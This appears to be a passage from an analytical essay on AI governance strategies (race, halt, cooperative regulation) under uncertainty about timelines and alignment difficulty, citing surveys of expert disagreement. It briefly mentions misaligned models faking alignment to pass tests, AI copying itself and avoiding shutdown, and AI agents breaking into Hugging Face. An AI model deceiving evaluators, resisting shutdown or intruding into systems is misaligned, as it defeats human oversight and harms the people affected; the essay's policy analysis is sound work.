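The difficulty of alignment also affects how useful ordinary regulation is. Martin and co-authors think that at moderate and hard levels, a misaligned model may pretend to be aligned. A law requiring developers to test their models would then be much less useful, because a dangerous model could pass the tests.

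### Three strategies compared

The analysis defines transformative AI as AI that can fully replace a human remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task. The table shows which strategy the authors favour, depending on how soon transformative AI arrives and how hard it is to align.

| Alignment difficulty | Under 5 years | 5 to 20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Race, or halt if AI is extremely close | Cooperative regulation | Cooperative regulation |
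| Moderate | Race or halt | Mostly cooperative regulation, with stronger oversight | Cooperative regulation |
| Very hard | Halt | Halt | Cooperative regulation |

Cooperative regulation is their default because it has the fewest dangers of its own. It doesn't put one government in charge of the technology, as a race might, or give up large benefits, as a halt would. But it needs time for laws to mature and defences to spread.

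The paper favours a race when time is short and alignment is still manageable. A central project could apply stricter safety methods than regulators could impose on several companies. Starting a race 20 years early would provoke rivals without bringing the advantage any sooner. If alignment is very hard, the paper calls the race a "suicide race", since it doesn't matter who builds an AI that nobody can control.

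They also favour a halt if AI is extremely close, even if alignment is fairly easy, because society would have had no time to prepare for misuse or for conflict between states. Their example of an extremely short timeline was 2027, which was three years away when they wrote and now begins next month. A reader who accepts both their reasoning and the AI Futures Project's forecasts should therefore prefer a halt almost regardless of how hard alignment is.

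The analysis lists Paul Christiano among the supporters of Cooperative Development. By November 2026 he thought superintelligence could be close and wanted companies to pause until their secrets were safe. His change of mind fits the table, but one case is weak evidence for it.

The table has serious limits. The authors judged where the boundaries between strategies lie after reading the literature and talking to experts. They also assume that all three strategies are possible, including that China would cooperate in good faith and that regulations would succeed in making companies test for alignment. They think governments are most likely to adopt cooperative regulation and least likely to adopt a halt, but they leave those odds out of the comparison. An entry that favours a halt therefore doesn't mean that campaigning for one is the best use of effort.

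The comparison also assumes no initial preference between the strategies, which the authors admit is unrealistic. Someone who thinks a race would probably start a war has a reason to oppose racing in every box of the table. That person can use the table only to see where the case for racing is less weak.

Light regulation with strong defences has no row or column of its own because the authors count defensive acceleration as a form of Cooperative Development. They leave out deterrence by sabotage altogether.

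### MIRI's ratings

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* includes deterrence and rates four scenarios by how much of each major danger they involve.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

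These ratings are also judgements, and they describe a halt that governments have managed to set up. A failed attempt could look quite different.

Even if a reader thinks alignment is easy and ignores the first column, the halt does at least as well as every other scenario on each remaining danger. To reject the halt, the reader therefore has to look beyond these ratings and argue that its drawbacks outweigh its advantages or that it would probably fail. MIRI lists slow benefits and difficulty of implementation among the halt's drawbacks, but neither affects the ratings. Alignment difficulty remains a crux because loss of control is the largest danger that a halt would prevent. Without that danger, the halt's other advantages might not be worth waiting decades for new medicines.

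MIRI also lists 12 points on which readers may disagree with its plan. Several concern the feasibility of a halt, the limits of defensive technology and the difficulty of alignment. Others concern states, such as MIRI's assumptions that the US and China will both come to treat advanced AI as a major strategic matter, and that China might threaten war if it learned that the US was seeking a decisive advantage.

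MIRI's plan assumes only that dangerous AI will arrive within years or decades, rather than centuries. Someone who expects it in 2055 can therefore accept the plan, whereas Martin and co-authors would prefer cooperative regulation if timelines were over 20 years, even if alignment were very hard. The two approaches may differ less in practice than this suggests. MIRI wants governments to build an "off switch" now, meaning the laws, institutions and technical means to stop dangerous AI projects worldwide, and to use it when there is the political will. A government following cooperative regulation could build one too.

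### Assumptions that depend on each other

A planner can't choose a position on each assumption separately, because some combinations are much more likely than others. Martin and co-authors expect longer timelines to go with slower takeoff. They also expect short timelines to favour attackers, since one attacker can use a new technology immediately while defenders have to persuade a whole society to adopt theirs. Hard alignment also favours attackers, because it makes defensive AI less reliable.

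Suppose, using invented numbers, that short timelines and a fast takeoff each have a 40% chance. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be 16% and the chance of neither would be 36%. But suppose a fast takeoff has a 70% chance if timelines are short and a 20% chance if they are long. The overall chance of a fast takeoff is still 40%, but the chance of both rises to 28% and the chance of neither rises to 48%. Governments that treated each assumption separately would therefore underestimate the chance of very difficult and fairly easy situations, and overestimate the chance of mixed ones.

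Low access thresholds undermine a treaty, but they also weaken the case for racing. If a rival can quickly copy whatever the leader builds, the lead may never become decisive, and Martin and co-authors think ordinary deterrence might then be enough to prevent war. If AI advances much faster than it spreads, the gaps between projects grow, and so does the pressure to race. Someone who changes their mind about access may have to reconsider both racing and a treaty.

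A fast takeoff makes a halt more urgent but leaves less time to negotiate one. A halt is easiest to arrange when people can see the danger well before it arrives, or when a sudden jump in AI capabilities frightens every major government at once.

### What it is worth to learn the answer

The effect of a single assumption is easier to see in one decision. Suppose an organisation can push either for a halt or for cooperative regulation. Pushing for a halt is worth 10 if an agreement is feasible and −2 if it isn't, while pushing for cooperative regulation is worth 4 either way. The loss is plausible because a failed halt might slow only the most careful developers, as Martin and co-authors point out.

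If p is the chance that an agreement is feasible, pushing for a halt is worth on average 10p − 2(1 − p), or 12p − 2. This equals 4 when p is 50%. The organisation should push for a halt if p is above 50% and for cooperative regulation if p is below it.

At exactly 50%, both choices are worth 4. If the organisation could find out beforehand whether an agreement is feasible, it would get 10 when it is and 4 when it isn't. Each outcome is equally likely, so the average is 7, which is 3 more than it would get by choosing without knowing. This gain is the value of information, the expected improvement from learning something before choosing.

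Learning whether a halt is feasible is worth most when the organisation is close to changing its mind. If p is 20%, the answer is worth only 1.2, because the organisation would probably choose regulation anyway. At 90% it is worth 0.6. If regulation were worth 11 instead of 4, feasibility would no longer be a crux and the answer would be worth nothing, because regulation would be better than even a feasible halt.

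Evidence is rarely conclusive, so suppose a round of trial inspections would indicate correctly, 80% of the time, whether an agreement is feasible. An encouraging result would raise p from 50% to 80% and make the halt worth 7.6. After a discouraging result, the organisation would choose regulation and get 4. The two results are equally likely, so the average is 5.8, which is 1.8 more than without the trial. The organisation should run the trial if its drawbacks, including any delay, amount to less than 1.8.

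This calculation needs a probability, and there may be no good way to choose one. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from ignorance rather than chance. It gives the example of a die with a star on one side and three other sides that might have stars, so the chance of rolling a star is at least one in six but could be as high as four in six. If that range were all anyone knew about the feasibility of a halt, pushing for one would be worth between 0 and 6. Regulation is worth 4, so the calculation wouldn't settle the choice, but it would show that better evidence about feasibility could be valuable.

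### What studies of disagreement found

If a few factual questions cause most of the disagreement about AI, answering them should bring people closer together. The best test so far suggests that it does so only slightly.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an eight-week project in April and May 2023 with 11 specialists who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

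At the start, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a permanent collapse) by 2100, while the median sceptic gave 0.1%. By the end the figures were 20% and 0.12%, and many participants said the discussions hadn't caused their changes. Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

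The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would most change their views. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair, the researchers expected the answer to narrow the disagreement from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of only about 5%. Questions about near-term economic effects and many widely discussed capabilities were weaker cruxes.

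Evidence could still matter, because the 5% is an average over possible answers, and an unlikely answer could change somebody's mind a great deal. People who disagree this much probably have no single question that would resolve most of their disagreement, or they would already disagree less. The concerned group's best questions were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were mostly about lethal technologies and AI seeking power in harmful ways. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which was closer to the real-world demonstrations that sceptics had asked for than to another theoretical argument, so it would be worth asking the same 22 people again.

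Much of the disagreement was about the longer term. Both groups gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The groups also disagreed about how often AI would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These differences rested on very general expectations: sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and concerned participants from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often driven others extinct.

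People can disagree widely about risk and still favour the same policy. One sceptic thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same response as a 25% chance. The study measured beliefs about catastrophe, but not views on which strategy governments should follow.

An earlier and larger project had a similar result. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that four months of discussion between specialists and superforecasters barely changed either side's views, despite rewards for persuasive arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the participants on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate, so their track record hasn't settled the argument either. The tournament also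 covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, so this overall result doesn't conflict with Todd's finding that superforecasters did worse than specialists on AI.

Experts who believe AI can be controlled seem more likely to want AGI built. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters, one viewing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. On a scale from 1 to 5, those who wanted AGI soon gave an average of 3.4 to the statement that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted AGI built.

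Field also found that the least worried experts knew the least about AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would all have reason to protect themselves and gain power. The link between knowledge and worry doesn't show that learning such concepts makes people worry, because worried people are more likely to read about them. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship.

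*Why They Disagree* (2025) used an algorithm to map arguments made on Lex Fridman's podcast and found that the disputes were mainly about causes and predictions, not morals. That supports looking for factual cruxes, although people on a podcast may prefer to argue about facts even when their values differ.

Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* is one of the few studies to ask directly about strategy. In October and November 2022, the think tank contacted 229 people with knowledge of longtermist AI governance and received 107 responses. The survey asked for their overall plan for managing transformative AI, their estimates of risk and timelines, and their views on funding 53 intermediate goals, so researchers can compare a person's forecasts with the goals that person would fund. But the survey predates ChatGPT, so the views it recorded may be badly out of date.

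*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on interviews with 25 experts, found that researchers at leading companies regularly discussed AI improving itself, while academics were generally sceptical. The difference could reflect better information inside the companies or the influence of colleagues. The adversarial collaboration offers some evidence that colleagues influence these views, because participants considered a change of mind among their peers one of the most informative things they could learn.

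### Acting without agreement

Since months of careful argument changed so little, governments and funders will probably have to act while experts still disagree. One approach is to hold a portfolio of strategies. In a comment on *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance*, Maas gave his own tentative preferences:

- By default, he would combine research on strategy, practical alignment work on existing systems, good precedents in today's rules, flexible institutions, a larger network of experts, and better institutions and norms generally.
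- If timelines were extremely short and alignment had a reasonable chance, he would switch to rules written specifically for transformative AI and to preparing the first AGI for a "pivotal act", a single intervention that reduces the danger from unsafe systems.
- If alignment had an extremely low chance of success, he would try to delay transformative AI or prevent it altogether.

Martin and co-authors largely share his last preference, but in the second case they would lean towards a halt because AI would be extremely close. Maas is open about his biases. He works on governance and international law, and distrusts drastic, hard-to-reverse actions when little is known. His default mix reflects that caution, and most of it would take years to produce results.

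Another approach is to start with steps that people support for different reasons. For *New Survey*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 51 experts from AGI companies, universities and civil society in 2023. The experts overwhelmingly supported assessing risks before deployment, testing for dangerous capabilities and having outsiders audit models. The 25 researchers interviewed in 2026 disagreed about timelines but tended to prefer transparency to fixed red lines.

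Wide agreement may also be a sign that a step is modest. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who judged that pragmatic measures and sensible regulation could reduce the worst risks but not eliminate them. They gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030. But the study's examples of a catastrophe included a loss of more than $100 billion, which is far less severe than extinction. Supporters and opponents of a halt could both accept these results. If alignment is at level 9, an audit that everybody supports may only document that nobody knows how to make the model safe.

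MIRI's off switch is a more ambitious step that people with different views might support. People who doubt that AI will escape control might still want governments to be able to stop a project that helps terrorists or threatens to upset the balance of power. The main objection is that governments could abuse the power to shut down AI projects, so sceptics of state power may not support the off switch.

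### Changing strategy later

Some strategies are much easier to leave than others. The table summarises what Martin and co-authors expect.

| Current strategy | Switch to cooperative regulation | Switch to a race | Switch to a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative regulation | Already there | Possible | Fairly easy, by tightening controls |
| Race | Hard, because it destroys trust | Already there | Hard, because it destroys trust |
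| Halt | Possible, with care | Probably infeasible | Already there |

A halt on AI research would need to be ended carefully, because chips may keep improving in the meantime. When the halt ends, developers could run new methods on much better hardware, and progress could be very sudden. Governments could reduce this danger by also limiting chip production, or by lifting the halt gradually.

The ability to switch can change the best first move. Suppose the organisation in the earlier example starts with cooperative regulation, learns later whether a halt is feasible, and switches if it is. The late halt is worth 8 instead of 10 because of the delay. Starting with regulation is worth 8p + 4(1 − p) on average, or 4 + 4p. Pushing for a halt immediately is better only if p is above 75%, compared with 50% when switching was impossible.

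But this advantage disappears if the organisation learns the answer too late. If a late halt were worth no more than regulation, the threshold would fall back to 50%. Someone with short timelines can therefore agree that flexibility is valuable and still want to push for a halt now.

Governments could decide in advance what would make them switch. Martin and co-authors suggest several triggers for a halt, including AI that can fully replace human researchers, AI that can copy itself without help, and the first human death caused by the deliberate actions of a misaligned AI. Even people who doubt that such a trigger will ever be met could support it. But Sarma and colleagues warn that people dispute the significance of such thresholds even as AI crosses them, and the researchers interviewed in 2026 were also sceptical of red lines.

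A trigger also has to come early enough to leave time for a response. One sign Sarma and colleagues would watch for is AI automating more than half of AI research. AI led 26% of Anthropic's research in August, and at the pace of the preceding months that share would pass 50% around January 2027. If a government needed a year to negotiate a halt and waited for that signal before starting, it would have no halt in place until 2028.
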